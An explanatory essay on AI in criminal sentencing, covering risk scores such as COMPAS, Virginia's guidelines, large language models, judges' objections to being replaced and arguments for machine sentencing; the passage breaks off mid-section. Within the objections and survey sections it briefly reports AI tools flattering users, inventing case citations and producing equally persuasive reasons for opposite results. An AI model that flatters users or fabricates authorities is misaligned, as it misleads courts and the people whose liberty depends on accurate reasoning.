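# Judges' objections to being replaced by AI, and AI as an adviser in sentencing

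## How judges sentence, and what AI tools offer them

Sentencing is the stage of a criminal case after conviction, when a court decides on a penalty such as a fine, supervision in the community or a prison term. In most legal systems, a judge makes that decision. Since the 1990s, many judges in the United States and in England and Wales have sentenced offenders with the help of a computed estimate of their chance of reoffending. Newer artificial intelligence (AI) systems can also propose the length of a sentence or write the judgment that explains it. Many judges welcome the help but say that AI must never replace them. Some critics respond that human judges make so many mistakes, and differ so much from one another, that software should decide instead. Others want AI to advise, with a judge making the decision and being accountable for it.

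In this dispute, *replacement* means that an AI system's output takes legal effect as the sentence without a judge deciding the case. A system has an *advisory role* when it gives the judge information, a risk score or a recommended sentence, and the judge is free to reject it. A judge who departs from the system's recommendation *overrides* it.

### What the judge decides

A legislature sets a maximum penalty for each offence and sometimes a minimum, and the two can be decades apart. Guidelines may narrow that range. In Virginia, whose tools and records are unusually well documented, guidelines cover about 95% of felony sentencings and give the judge a low end, a midpoint and a high end. The judge must state in court that the guidelines have been reviewed, and may then depart from them. According to the Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission's *2025 Annual Report* (2025), judges stayed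 within the recommended range in 81% of 17,866 cases in the 2025 fiscal year. In murder cases, they stayed within it 68% of the time and went above it in a quarter of cases.

Within the range, a judge needs a reason to choose one sentence over another, and the reasons come from the purposes of punishment. Retribution means giving offenders the punishment they deserve, in proportion to the harm they did and their blame for it. Deterrence means discouraging the offender and everyone else from committing the crime in future. Incapacitation prevents crime by keeping offenders where they cannot commit it. Rehabilitation tries to change offenders through treatment, training or supervision so that they no longer want or need to offend.

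These purposes can support different sentences in the same case. For an unemployed 19-year-old burglar, incapacitation is a reason for a longer term, because young offenders reoffend more often than older ones. But young offenders are also less mature, which for retribution is a reason for a shorter term, and a judge who cares most about rehabilitation may want no prison at all. The facts about the burglar don't determine how much each purpose should count, so the judge has to decide.

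Judges increase a sentence for aggravating facts, such as a weapon, a vulnerable victim or a long record, and reduce it for mitigating facts, such as a guilty plea, a minor role or real remorse. Only some of these facts are recorded in databases. In *Man and Machine* (2026), the Leuven researchers Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review the evidence on AI in criminal courts and give remorse and a gang tattoo as examples of what a judge can notice and an algorithm cannot. They add that judges react to things that carry little or no information, such as demeanour or their own fatigue.

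Finally, the judge gives reasons, and a higher court can correct the sentence on appeal. This constrains judges more in some jurisdictions than in others. Virginia provides for a written explanation when a judge departs from the guidelines, but under the Code of Virginia (2006), failure to follow the guidelines procedure was not a ground for appeal.

### Risk assessment instruments

A risk assessment instrument uses recorded facts, such as age and convictions, to score how likely a person is to reoffend or miss court. Although people call these tools AI in public debate, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that those in use around the world mostly rely on classical statistics. They could identify only one working system built on advanced machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board. One likely reason is that the inputs are few and simple. Machine learning helps most with rich data such as images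 or text, and it can add little when the data are a dozen facts about a criminal record.

The best-known instrument is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), which the American company Northpointe, now trading as equivant, first developed in 1998. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed its use at sentencing in *State v. Loomis*. The company's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012) sets out its score for violent reoffending as a weighted sum:

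risk = −w₁(age) − w₂(age at first arrest) + w₃(history of violence) + w₄(vocational and educational problems) + w₅(history of non-compliance)

Each weight w reflects how strongly that factor correlated, in the company's study data, with later offences against people. The minus signs mean that being older and having started offending later both lower the score. When critics wrote that COMPAS used 137 inputs, equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* replied that the risk assessment uses six, and that most of the other questions in the questionnaire measure needs such as housing or drug treatment.

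The software then turns the raw sum into a decile, from 1 to 10, by comparing it with the scores of a reference group of offenders. Deciles 1 to 4 count as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. Someone in decile 8 scored higher than about 70% of the reference group, but the decile by itself doesn't give the probability that they will reoffend. According to the guide, a low decile need not mean a low risk if the reference group is made up of very violent offenders.

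The score depends heavily on age. The guide describes a man of 51 with five arrests for violent or weapons offences, first arrested at 33, who has never broken the terms of supervision. His score is in decile 3. If he were 25 and first arrested at 16, with the rest of his record unchanged, it would be in decile 8.

The Level of Service Inventory-Revised (LSI-R), which dates from the 1990s and is among the most widely used instruments for sentencing and probation, works similarly. Its designers used criminological research to choose the factors and decide how to combine them, as a more systematic alternative to a clinician's impression. Courts in England and Wales have relied on the scoring component of the Offender Assessment System (OASys) since the late 1990s. The score goes into the pre-sentence report that the judge reads. Freiberger (2024), in *AI be the judge*, points out that a person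 could calculate the score by hand.

The Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission's *2012 Annual Report* (2012) describes how staff built the state's tool for nonviolent offenders. They took a sample of more than 1,500 drug and property offenders who had left custody in 1991 and 1992 and checked which of them were convicted of a new felony within three years. They then used logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the odds of a yes-or-no outcome, to find which facts were associated with reconviction, and turned those facts into points on a worksheet. Race was a statistically significant predictor, but the Commission removed it because it regarded race as a proxy for social and economic disadvantage. It kept age, sex, marital status and employment.

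The legislature wanted to divert a quarter of the eligible prison-bound offenders to other sanctions, so the Commission set the cut-off at nine points to produce that share. People at or below the cut-off had a one-in-eight chance of a new felony conviction. The worksheet recommends an alternative to ordinary incarceration for them, and the judge chooses which, if any, to impose. The Commission has since revised the tool and split it into one version for drug offenders and one for larceny and fraud. In fiscal year 2025, the tool recommended an alternative for 49% of 4,225 offenders, and judges gave one to just under half of those.

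### Sentence recommendation systems

A sentence recommendation system proposes a sentence or a range, usually based on past sentences in similar cases. This does not require AI either. Virginia's Commission built the first version of its current guidelines using 105,624 felony cases from 1988 to 1992. It calculated the time similar offenders had served, dropped the shortest and longest quarters, and used the rest as the range, with the median as its midpoint. It also raised the figures slightly to allow for time off for good behaviour. The resulting range for a first-time seller of cocaine or heroin was 7 to 16 months. The legislature then ordered much higher midpoints for violent offenders, a choice about punishment that could not be derived from past data.

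A machine-learning version would find the patterns itself. In the basic design Freiberger describes, developers train a model on records of past offenders, their offences and the sentences they received, and the model uses the patterns in those records to propose sentences for new cases. If every armed robber in the records got ten years, the model will propose ten years for the next one. When hundreds of facts interact, the patterns may be too complex for anyone to explain why the model proposed a particular sentence.

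A recommendation system trained on past sentences predicts how judges would sentence. Its accuracy can be measured only against what courts used to do, including whatever they did badly, whereas a risk instrument's predictions can be checked against whether people reoffend. Elizabeth Tiarks, a criminal law lecturer at Aberdeen whom Freiberger interviewed, asks why anyone who thinks judges' decisions are the problem would train algorithms on them. Removing ethnicity from the records does not stop a system from learning ethnic bias in past sentences, because postcode or income can carry much of the same information.

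### Large language models

A large language model is an AI system trained on text that can summarise a file, answer legal questions and draft a judgment. It writes piece by piece, each time picking a likely continuation of the text so far, which includes the judge's request and any attached documents. It has no worksheet of factors and no fixed weights for age or prior convictions. It may produce different text when run twice on the same file, and a fluent paragraph may include a claim that is not in the file. But the model can take in material that a points table leaves out, such as a victim's statement or a psychiatrist's letter.

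Herbert Dixon, a retired judge of the Superior Court of the District of Columbia, told the ABA Journal's *Judged by an Algorithm* that judges already use AI routinely to summarise documents, build timelines, and draft administrative orders and opinions. The same article cites a 2024 survey in which fewer than 10% of general courts were using generative AI or planning to within a year. Both can be true if individual judges adopted the tools before their courts did, and a 2024 figure is old for this technology. Neither Dixon's account nor the survey is specifically about sentencing. In December 2024, China announced a judicial platform that an official described as a legal assistant for judges.

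### From the file to the sentence

Put together, the tools cover nearly the whole route from the facts to the sentence.

1. A probation officer or prosecutor gathers the facts: the criminal record, the circumstances of the offence, often an interview with the offender.
2. A risk assessment instrument turns some of those facts into a score.
3. Guidelines or a recommendation system turn the facts, and sometimes the score, into a proposed sentence.
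4. A judge, a clerk or a large language model drafts the judgment.
5. The judge decides, pronounces the sentence and gives reasons.

Everything up to the fourth step is advice as long as a judge then takes the fifth and decides the case. Replacement begins when the proposed sentence or drafted judgment takes legal effect without a judge having decided the case. By that test, every tool described so far is advisory, even a language model that writes the entire judgment, if a judge then makes the decision. A judge who signs the draft without reading it has done little more than formally complete the fifth step.

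Advice can also change which sentences a judge has to explain, without binding the judge. Virginia scores people convicted of sexual offences on a separate instrument, and a high score raises the top of the recommended range by 50% (28 to 33 points), 100% (34 to 43) or 300% (44 or more). The bottom and midpoint of the range don't change. A judge who imposes a term in the added part of the range is following the guidelines, whereas without the increase the same term would have been a departure that required an explanation. Judges have used the added range sparingly. Calculated from the Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission's figures for 2025, they used it in 8 of 72 sexual assault cases with a raised ceiling, and in none of 61 rape cases.

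### What a risk score can get wrong

Suppose a court sentences 1,000 offenders, 300 of whom will reoffend if released. A tool flags as likely to reoffend 70% of those 300 and 30% of the other 700.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 210 | 90 | 300 |
| Will not reoffend | 210 | 490 | 700 |
| Total | 420 | 580 | 1,000 |

A *false positive* is a person the tool flags as likely to reoffend who does not. The 210 false positives here are 30% of the people who would not reoffend, which statisticians call the false positive rate. They are also 50% of the people the tool flagged, and this is the figure that matters to a judge sentencing a flagged offender. The 90 people in the top right are false negatives, whom the tool did not flag but who go on to reoffend.

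The 50% depends heavily on how common reoffending is. If only 100 of the 1,000 were going to reoffend, the same tool would flag 70 of them and 270 of the others, so nearly four in five of its flags would be wrong.

Overall accuracy is a poor guide. The tool is right about 700 people out of 1,000, but so is a tool that never flags anybody. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that when reoffending is rarer, at under 5%, predicting that no one will reoffend is more than 95% accurate. Researchers therefore prefer other measures.

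*Calibration* measures how closely the probabilities a tool reports match what then happens. If a calibrated tool gives a group of people a 10% chance of reoffending, about 10% of them reoffend. In the example, half of the flagged people reoffend, as do about 16% of the rest (90 of 580). A tool that reported those two probabilities would be perfectly calibrated but would still produce the 210 false positives, because calibration doesn't distinguish between people within a group.

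The *AUC*, or area under the curve, measures that separation. It is the chance that the tool gives a randomly chosen person who will reoffend a higher score than a randomly chosen person who will not, with a tie counting as half. A coin toss gets 0.5 and a perfect tool gets 1. Here the chance that the tool flags only the future reoffender is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. The chance that it treats the two alike is 0.42, half of which is 0.21, so the AUC is 0.49 + 0.21 = 0.70. That is the score equivant calls the increasingly accepted standard for well-designed instruments in criminal justice. So a tool that meets the industry's benchmark can be wrong about half of the people it flags.

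Most risk assessment tools in use give a range of scores, and someone must choose the score at which "high risk" starts. A lower cut-off identifies more of the people who would reoffend, but it also labels more people high risk who would not. Data can show the size of each effect, but not which matters more. Virginia set its cut-off at nine points to meet the legislature's target for diverting people from prison.

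### Prediction and desert

Even a perfect prediction would not settle the judge's decision. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write the machine's prediction of whether a person will offend again or miss court as f(X), where X is the recorded facts. They write the judge's prediction of the same thing as g(X, U, ε), where U is what only the judge can see and ε is the noise from irrelevant cues. They treat the decision separately because the judge may also weigh deterrence and retribution.

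A risk score is directly relevant to incapacitation, and to rehabilitation to the extent that it helps direct people to programmes. It does not help a judge decide what punishment an offender deserves. The COMPAS violent-risk score, for example, leaves out the offence for which the court is sentencing. The *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* explains that the current offence was unimportant for predicting general violent reoffending, which is a sound statistical reason to omit it. But two people of the same age and history then get the same score even if one has stolen a car and the other has nearly killed someone, a difference that is central to retribution.

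The factors that raise an offender's risk score can also be signs that he needs help. Judges and probation officers in Virginia's pilot courts told evaluators in 2000 that an unmarried, unemployed man under 20 started with a score right at the cut-off, so any further point meant he was not recommended for an alternative to prison. They knew that such men reoffend more, but they also thought this group most needed help. The Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission replied that the instrument was meant to identify low-risk offenders and did not assess who would benefit from treatment.

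## Why judges object to being replaced

Most of the judges who speak publicly about AI are senior, and few of them routinely sentence people. Sir Geoffrey Vos has lectured on AI repeatedly since 2024 as Master of the Rolls, the head of civil justice in England and Wales. Lord Briggs, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, discusses civil claims in *AI and Civil Justice* (2026). Unusually, Richard Niall, Chief Justice of the Australian state of Victoria, discusses sentencing directly in *AI and the Judicial System* (2025).

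They are all happy for AI to summarise documents or speed up administration, but they don't want it to take over the judge's decision, at least in serious cases. Some of their objections would disappear if the software became good enough, but others would apply even to a machine that never made a mistake.

### Bias, false citations and other defects

Andrew Bell, Chief Justice of New South Wales, calls his approach to AI "relatively conservative". Vos (2026), in *The implications of the development of artificial intelligence on the judiciary*, lists Bell's worries: poor training data, built-in bias, outright failure, leaks of confidential information, weak cyber-security, and invented facts and citations. Bell also dislikes the confident tone of AI's answers, how easily it abandons them when challenged, its flattery of users, and users' ignorance of how it works. He was lecturing on company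 directors' duties rather than machine sentencing, but most of his objections apply to sentencing too, since a sentence based on an invented previous conviction, for example, is unjust.

Vos replies that humans are biased too, and that it is illogical to hold AI to a different standard. He blames false citations on the lawyer or judge who uses them without checking. That is a good defence of AI as an adviser but a poor one of AI as a replacement, which would remove the human who checks the output. In *Justice for all, justice for the accused* (2026), a speech at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, Vos also said it was pointless to dwell on today's hallucinations when they would very likely soon be gone. Niall also regards such errors as a practical problem, not an existential one.

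If they are right, most of Bell's list is a reason to wait, but the difficulty of seeing how a system reached its answer may last longer. Vos (2025), in *Keynote speech by the Master of the Rolls*, said that people can track the results of machine decisions but will find it increasingly hard to check the method. He also said that in some countries' experiments, machines had produced equally compelling reasons for opposite decisions. If a system can justify four years in prison as persuasively as seven, an appeal court can learn little from its written reasons about why it chose seven. Judges can rationalise too, but an appeal court at least knows that a person held the view and was willing to sign it.

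### Empathy and mercy

Lord Sumption, a retired Supreme Court justice, made the best-known version of this argument in the *Daily Telegraph* in June 2026. According to Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*, he wrote that AI cannot empathise with people, "with their aspirations, their failings and their follies". He thinks a judge's impressions and moral and emotional responses are a proper part of judging, and that analytical logic cannot replace them.

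Vos (2024), in *Are rights sufficiently human in the age of the machine?*, tried to say which decisions this covers. He described a spectrum from mechanical decisions, such as the amount of a pension or of damages for an injury, to decisions that depend on empathy. His examples of the latter include taking a child from its parents, switching off life support, and sentencing someone who has put forward emotional mitigation. The Law Gazette reported that he proposed a fundamental right to human oversight of decisions like these.

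The argument assumes that the right sentence sometimes depends on understanding what the offender was going through, and that only a being with feelings can respond to that properly. The second assumption is doubtful, because a system without feelings might still learn how much weight a fair judge gives to grief or remorse. In the same lecture, Vos himself predicted that AI would fairly soon handle tasks involving empathy at least as reliably as people do. Six months later, he accepted that some people might prefer a machine to decide about child custody or the end of a life, because a machine would take the emotion out of the decision.

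He then fell back on the claim that machines "cannot actually show mercy", which is harder to answer. Software can produce a shorter sentence, but mercy usually means that someone who could justly punish decides to hold back. If the offender and the public value that decision itself, and not just the shorter sentence, the software's accuracy doesn't matter. But this changes the question from who decides better to who should decide.

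Niall is more concerned with unusual cases. He says that mercy cannot be quantified, and that AI is predictive and tends towards the average, whereas a judge has to consider what is unique about the case. Australian judges sentence by "instinctive synthesis", weighing all the facts together instead of adding or subtracting time for each one. Their appeal courts have warned that relying too much on sentencing statistics can distort this process. Niall accepts that AI would make sentences more consistent, but points out that consistency is often in tension with individualised justice.

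He overstates how strongly a model will tend toward the average sentence. A model that takes in many facts about a case need not return the typical sentence, just as a judge who knows the typical sentence need not impose it. The danger is greatest when few past cases contain the decisive fact. A judge does have an advantage there, but it is less clear how often that happens. Some of what a judge sees as individualised justice may look to everyone else like the luck of which judge heard the case.

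### Public trust

Lord Reed, the President of the UK Supreme Court, told students in February 2026 that AI was a "public trust" issue for the courts. Botsford reports in *Supreme Court president raises alarm over AI deciding legal cases* that he asked them to imagine losing a dispute over a child because AI had decided it, and whether they would trust the legal process. "I suspect you wouldn't," he said. Sumption predicts the same distrust of adverse AI decisions in general. Niall explains that such distrust would matter because court orders authorise the state to lock people up or evict them, and compliance depends on people respecting the process that led to the order.

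The evidence for the prediction is thin. At Reed's event, a research director from the polling company Ipsos said that the British public was very concerned about AI replacing human judgment, but Botsford gives no figure, and the concern wasn't specifically about courts. Reed's example also considers only the loser. People who lose in front of a human judge are often unhappy too, so a fair test would compare them with people who lost in front of a machine.

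Vos used to say that people would never accept machines making intimate decisions about their lives. In May 2025 he called that statement "perhaps too unequivocal", recalling a school debate about speed cameras in which the prevailing view was that the public would never put up with them. Vos (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary*, went further and said that young people do not share their elders' hostility to machine decisions, though he cited no survey of their views on this. He often mentions eBay, which reportedly settles 60 million disputes a year, 90% of them without human intervention. But those users chose eBay and are mostly arguing about small purchases, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how a prisoner or a victim would react to a sentence decided by a machine.

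So trust is a reason to keep human judges only as long as people trust them more than AI. Polls and experiments could test whether people do, and the answer could change within a generation.

### Dependence on a few companies

Briggs points out that lawyers and judges practise a vocation under professional rules, and that judges also swear to do justice "without fear or favour". A very small number of large corporations, mainly American, own the AI platforms that offer legal services. They owe the United Kingdom no loyalty and, in his view, are not regulated by it. They exist to make money, he says, "and maybe one day to rule the world". Reed has also raised the problem of regulating an industry controlled by a few companies in one country.

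This is a strong objection to buying an AI judge from a technology company. It is a weaker objection to replacing judges in general, because a state can build its own tools, as Virginia did with its risk worksheets. Briggs says that Brazil, whose courts have a backlog of about 80 million cases, strongly prefers its judges to use AI that the courts provide. But if a justice ministry ran the system that sentenced people, the government would control the judge.

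### An independent and impartial tribunal

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights gives anyone facing a criminal charge the right to a fair and public hearing "by an independent and impartial tribunal established by law". This right also covers sentencing. In *V v United Kingdom* (1999), the European Court of Human Rights held that a government minister could not set the minimum term for a child convicted of murder, because that was a sentencing decision and a minister is not independent of the government.

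Vos has changed his mind about whether Article 6 rules out a machine. In 2024 he doubted that it did, because AI decisions might one day be shown to be fair and impartial. By May 2025 he thought an AI probably did not qualify as an independent and impartial tribunal, though he could "see both sides". He argued that a machine can mimic independence but cannot have it, since its programming and training determine every response. He acknowledged that upbringing and education shape judges too, but said that we already allow for such influences when we call humans independent and impartial, and that the crucial difference is that machines lack human emotions. In August 2026 he repeated that an AI can "probably never" be such a tribunal, a view "with which some disagree". Niall considers the question open under similar words in Victoria's human rights charter.

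The argument that a machine cannot be impartial because it has no emotions is weak, since we normally ask judges to set their feelings aside in order to be impartial. The European Court's usual tests of independence, which include how a tribunal's members are appointed, how long they serve and what protects them from outside pressure, support a better argument. Somebody has to choose, train and update sentencing software, and whoever can change its settings can change thousands of future sentences without persuading or removing a single judge. A machine would therefore need an equivalent of a judge's security of tenure. A legislature might be able to provide that, for example by giving an independent commission sole control over updates, so this objection need not be permanent.

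Vos also noted that if a machine cannot be a tribunal, as he argued, a judge's decision that relies on machine learning might breach Article 6 as well, and that states might have to soften the article so that judges could use AI at all. The Convention binds only the European states that have joined it. For courts elsewhere, the argument depends on their own constitutions and statutes, which legislatures can sometimes amend.

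### The last resort

If a government computer miscalculates someone's pension, they can go to court, but if the court gets it wrong and the appeal fails, there is usually nowhere else to go. Vos sees this as the essential difference between judicial decisions and all the others we already leave to machines. He said at the Old Bailey that it must be a fundamental right to have other humans determine final outcomes, at least for people who have not agreed in advance to another method.

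Vos recognises the reply that a machine could make the first decision if a human judge heard the appeal, but he doesn't settle the question. The suggestion is attractive for damages claims but works less well for sentencing. Appeal courts generally do not change a sentence just because they would have chosen a different one, since the law gives the sentencing judge some latitude. If they gave software the same latitude, most of its sentences would stand without any human having chosen them. An offender with a short sentence might also serve it before the appeal was heard. To protect people properly, the appeal judge would have to sentence them afresh, and anyone who didn't appeal would still have been sentenced only by the machine.

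Vos (2025), in *What a difference a year makes*, worries that human thinking may stop influencing the law if people lose the ability to check a machine's decisions, since the machine decides using knowledge from a given point in time. This worry applies mainly to appeal courts, because most individual sentences set no precedent, and legislatures and guideline commissions could still revise the goals set for the software.

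### Punishment as condemnation

Philosophers offer an argument that the judges only hint at. In *The Expressive Function of Punishment* (1965), Joel Feinberg distinguished punishments from penalties such as parking tickets. Both deprive people of something, but a punishment also expresses disapproval and indignation. In *Punishment, Communication, and Community* (2001), Antony Duff added that this message is meant for the offender, as a responsible person who can understand it and respond, ideally by repenting.

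On this view, condemnation seems to lack something when it comes from someone who could never do wrong or be held to account. *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), by the American law professors Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson, is probably the best published statement of this idea as an argument about AI. They argue that in a democracy, people who judge others should themselves be liable to judgment, so that the roles could in principle be reversed. A judge can commit a crime, be tried and go to prison, but software can't. They base their argument on democratic equality rather than a theory of punishment, but it supplies something Feinberg and Duff leave out, a reason why whoever condemns others must also be able to be held to account. They chose this basis because they expected arguments about machine errors to weaken as the technology improved.

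The best reply comes from Feinberg's own definition, which allows the condemnation to come from the people in whose name the authority punishes rather than from the authority itself. A court sentences in the name of the state or the public, and citizens can answer for what they do. When a legislature makes a life sentence mandatory for murder, the judge who pronounces the sentence didn't choose it, yet few people would say that the sentence fails to condemn. Perhaps software could likewise deliver the public's condemnation.

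But a legislature that fixes a sentence has debated it and voted for it. Nobody has done that with the sentence a model produces for a particular burglar, and the length of a sentence is part of how the public says how bad the crime was. So the argument supports having a person adopt the sentence as their own. A judge who considered a recommendation and agreed with it would meet that requirement, even without having thought of the number first. The argument also has little force for a speeding fine, which hardly condemns anyone.

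### Where the judges disagree

Vos would allow machine decisions by consent. In October 2025, he asked whether offenders should be able to choose between a machine and a human before being sentenced. By August 2026, he was arguing that courts should not impose machine decisions on anyone without their fully informed consent, and that even with consent, courts would need new legislation before they could abandon human judges. He sees no problem with consent between competent businesses, some of which can already choose AI arbitration for small construction disputes.

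Sentencing is a much harder case, and Vos has only raised the question. An offender in custody who hears that a machine could pass sentence today, but a judge only in three months, is not choosing very freely. Offenders with good lawyers could run the software beforehand and pick whichever option looked more lenient. The victim would not have consented.

Briggs calls replacement a "democratic question", which the public should decide because the public pays. He guesses that the average taxpayer would let a robot decide a dispute over a second-hand kettle, but would currently want a human when liberty, home, access to children or financial ruin was at stake. He expects these preferences to change. This approach gives an offender less protection than Vos's, because a right to refuse would apply whatever the majority thought. Vos notes that few people have any contact with criminal justice in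 a given year. A majority might therefore vote for cheap machine sentencing on the assumption that it would only happen to other people.

Other judges would set different limits on AI. Joanna Smith, an English High Court judge, sees "definitely scope" for AI in decision-making and gave traffic and parking disputes as examples (Janes, 2026, *High Court Judge Says AI Could Be Used In Simple Cases*). Niall is much stricter. He wants humans to keep finding the facts, exercising discretion and writing the reasons. He even thinks that a tool that gives a sentencing judge a score or a recommendation goes beyond support and exercises discretion, and that relying on it could threaten judicial independence. His objection would apply to many advisory tools already in use, as well as to replacement.

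### What judges say when researchers ask them

Speeches reflect the views only of judges who want to give them. In 2025, Erin Solovey, Brian Flanagan and Daniel Chen held three one-hour focus groups with 12 serving British judges. Five sat on the UK Supreme Court, one on the Court of Appeal, five on the High Court and one in the County Court. The researchers asked how the judges worked, which tasks needed a human and where AI might help, then sorted the transcripts into themes.

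*AI-Curiosity on the Bench*, by Solovey, Flanagan and Chen, reports that the stakes of a case mattered a great deal to the judges. One judge could accept a "cheap and cheerful" tool for a £500 argument about a used car but struggled to see any role for AI in the decision to send somebody to prison. Others spoke of the catharsis of a trial, in which the loser at least feels heard. One judge imagined society insisting on principle that a human decide whether to take children from their families: "It doesn't matter whether the AI would do it better." It was acknowledged in the same discussion that society might feel differently after 15 years of AI deciding everything else.

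The judges thought AI could help with sentencing by analysing the background and precedents and recommending a sentence, which is the kind of help that troubles Niall. One serving judge went further and said that for most minor offences, human involvement was "negative" because it let judges' slightly subjective preferences affect the outcome.

Twelve judges are too few to represent the profession, and this group consisted disproportionately of senior judges. Supreme Court justices don't normally sentence anyone. Solovey and colleagues kept the quotations anonymous, so readers can't tell whether the remark about minor offences came from someone who sentences regularly. One researcher did all the coding, and the judges' complaints about unreliable answers concern tools available in 2025. The study shows what reasons judges give, but not how common each view is. The researchers mention a representative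 survey of Portuguese judges, who were likewise wary of robot judges but enthusiastic about AI clerks.

In December 2025, a team based at Northwestern University emailed a five-minute survey to a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 active US federal bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges, and 112 (22.3%) replied. Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* that just over 60% of the judges who replied had used at least one AI tool in their work, but 22.4% used one weekly or daily. Legal research was the most common use, at 30%. Of the 110 judges who answered the question, five said they used AI to "inform decisions" and two said they used it to "make decisions". The survey had no question about what those two judges meant.

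Optimists and pessimists were almost equally common, with some variation by type of judge:

| Type of judge | Optimistic about AI in the judiciary | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Magistrate | 46.7% | 30.0% |
| District | 40.5% | 47.6% |
| Bankruptcy | 40.0% | 50.0% |

District judges are the most relevant here because they sentence people for serious federal crimes, while bankruptcy judges don't sentence anyone. But the numbers of concerned and optimistic district judges differ by only three. Even for the whole sample, Jaitley and colleagues estimate a margin of error of about nine percentage points, assuming the judges who replied resemble those who didn't. Judges with strong feelings about AI may have been more likely to reply. The researchers also didn't define "AI", and 15 judges who said they didn't use it at work had just reported using one of the listed tools.

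The survey did not ask whether AI should replace judges, so its even split doesn't show what they think about that. The written comments are more informative, and most are about invented cases, floods of AI-written filings and the loss of skills. One judge's clerk tested a tool that cited 11 cases, 10 of them fake. Hardly anyone mentioned mercy or the dignity of a human hearing. One very concerned judge wrote that if the long-term goal was to replace judges, "then fine, we should embrace it", but that otherwise judges and clerks needed to keep doing their own research and analysis. Federal judges were mostly thinking about AI's everyday reliability rather than the principles discussed at length in the British and Australian lectures.

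### Whether judges are protecting their jobs

Judges have an obvious interest in concluding that they cannot be replaced, as Vos himself points out. He said in April 2026 that many lawyers and judges "want to believe" that they are indispensable, and warned in August that they would damage public confidence if they seemed "protectionist or self-serving". Briggs includes himself among the judges who want to preserve their usefulness, and urges them to identify their irreplaceable human qualities and "sell them to the public". One judge in the focus groups feared that AI would make the work less fun. High Court judges usually take a large pay cut to join the bench, and fewer good lawyers would do so without the intellectual challenge.

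Not everything judges say and do fits easily with the charge that they simply want to protect their jobs. Some have volunteered to hand over small claims, parking disputes and minor sentencing, and Vos withdrew a claim about what the public would never accept, even though it helped the judges' case. Sumption has retired and has no post to lose. But the work judges are most willing to give up is often the work they find boring, and a self-interested profession might well give that up too.

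Judges have an interest in not being replaced, but their objections can still be right. The strength of the argument that whoever controls the software controls the sentences depends on its premises, which anyone can examine, and not on who makes it. Self-interest matters more when judges ask to be taken at their word, as they do when they predict that the public will not accept a machine's decision. Neither Reed nor Sumption is known to have offered data for that prediction, and judges are not especially well placed to know what the public will accept.

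## The case for letting AI decide sentences

Supporters of replacement start from a principle that judges share, which is that courts should treat like cases alike. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Offenders who have done similar things in similar circumstances should get similar sentences.
2. Human judges often fail to achieve this, because the sentence depends partly on who hears the case.
3. Software could do it better, for less money, and could put its reasons on record.
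4. Whoever or whatever sentences best should do the sentencing.

*Sentencing by Computer*, by the Australian legal scholars Mirko Bagaric and Gabrielle Wolf (2018), supports the second premise with figures from Dallas, where the median sentence ranged from 60 months with one federal judge to 121.5 months with another. Some of that gap may come from differences in the cases they heard. To the extent that it doesn't, an offender assigned to a harsher judge can spend years longer in prison for reasons unrelated to the crime.

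The third premise is a prediction about technology that could prove wrong. Many judges reject the fourth because they think that only a person may condemn another person, however good the software is. Defenders of replacement concentrate on different premises, so refuting one of them does not refute the others.

### Judging the output

The American law professor Eugene Volokh (2019), in *Chief Justice Robots*, argues that we should evaluate an AI judge by what it produces and ignore how it works. He offered this as a thought experiment, before language models could draft a passable judgment.

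In Volokh's test, a program competes against, say, ten average performers on ten tasks. A panel of experts, such as retired judges, assesses all the answers without knowing which came from the program. The program passes if it does at least as well as the average human. Volokh calls this the Modified John Henry Test, after the folk hero who raced a steam drill and won. The railway only needed a drill that was more cost-effective than ordinary workers, even if it couldn't beat John Henry.

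Most legal questions have no established correct answer to check against, so the panel judges opinions by how persuasive it finds them. The program applies the same test internally. It writes the most persuasive opinion it can for each possible result, estimates how persuasive each opinion is, and chooses the result with the highest estimate. For a burglar, it might compare the best cases for probation, one year in prison and two years in prison. Volokh includes choosing a proper sentence among the judgments the panel would assess. If the panel values compassion, it can score opinions for that too. Volokh thinks we need compassionate judgments, but that a judge need not be compassionate to produce them.

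Volokh would first have the AI draft opinions for human judges to check. If they almost never had to correct it, the court would promote it, as a law firm promotes a reliable associate to partner and stops reviewing every brief. He accepts that this would require amending the US Constitution, which he reads as assuming that judges are human.

Volokh's argument is weakest where it relies on persuasion. He trusts retired judges to resist manipulation, and asks what more anyone could want than an opinion that convinces them. But if machines can argue equally well for opposite results, as Vos said they had in some experiments, a small difference in rhetoric would decide the sentence. Volokh also concedes that the opinion would not truly describe how the machine reached its result. He thinks the same is often true of human judges, which is fair, but it weakens the promise of reasons on record,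 because the justification the public gets might not be the real reason for the sentence.

Small tests also miss rare but serious mistakes. A program that gets one sentence in 200 grossly wrong has about a 95% chance of getting through ten cases without such a mistake. A thousand cases would almost certainly expose it, but the experts would have to read them all. The size of the test matters more for a program than for a judge, because a bad program could affect every courtroom in the country instead of just one.

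Amin Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, argues against ever ignoring how an AI system reaches its decisions. Even if the system accurately predicted what a good judge would decide, he argues, its prediction would come from correlations between features such as patterns of syntax in legal texts. Volokh anticipates this kind of objection. He imagines one machine that follows legal rules and another that generates millions of opinions and screens them against precedent, and says we should use the second if it writes better judgments. That seems right for cases like those the machine was tested on. For unfamiliar cases, however, the method is some of the best evidence of what the machine will do, so there is a practical reason to care about it.

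### Comparing software with actual judges

In *Predicting Proportionality* (2018), Vincent Chiao, a philosopher of criminal law, proposes a more modest algorithm, which would predict what a judge in the same jurisdiction would regard as a proportionate sentence. One advantage is that nobody has to settle what punishment is for, because the algorithm can learn from the sentences of judges who disagree about deterrence and retribution. Chiao argues that this approach need not undermine justice in individual cases.

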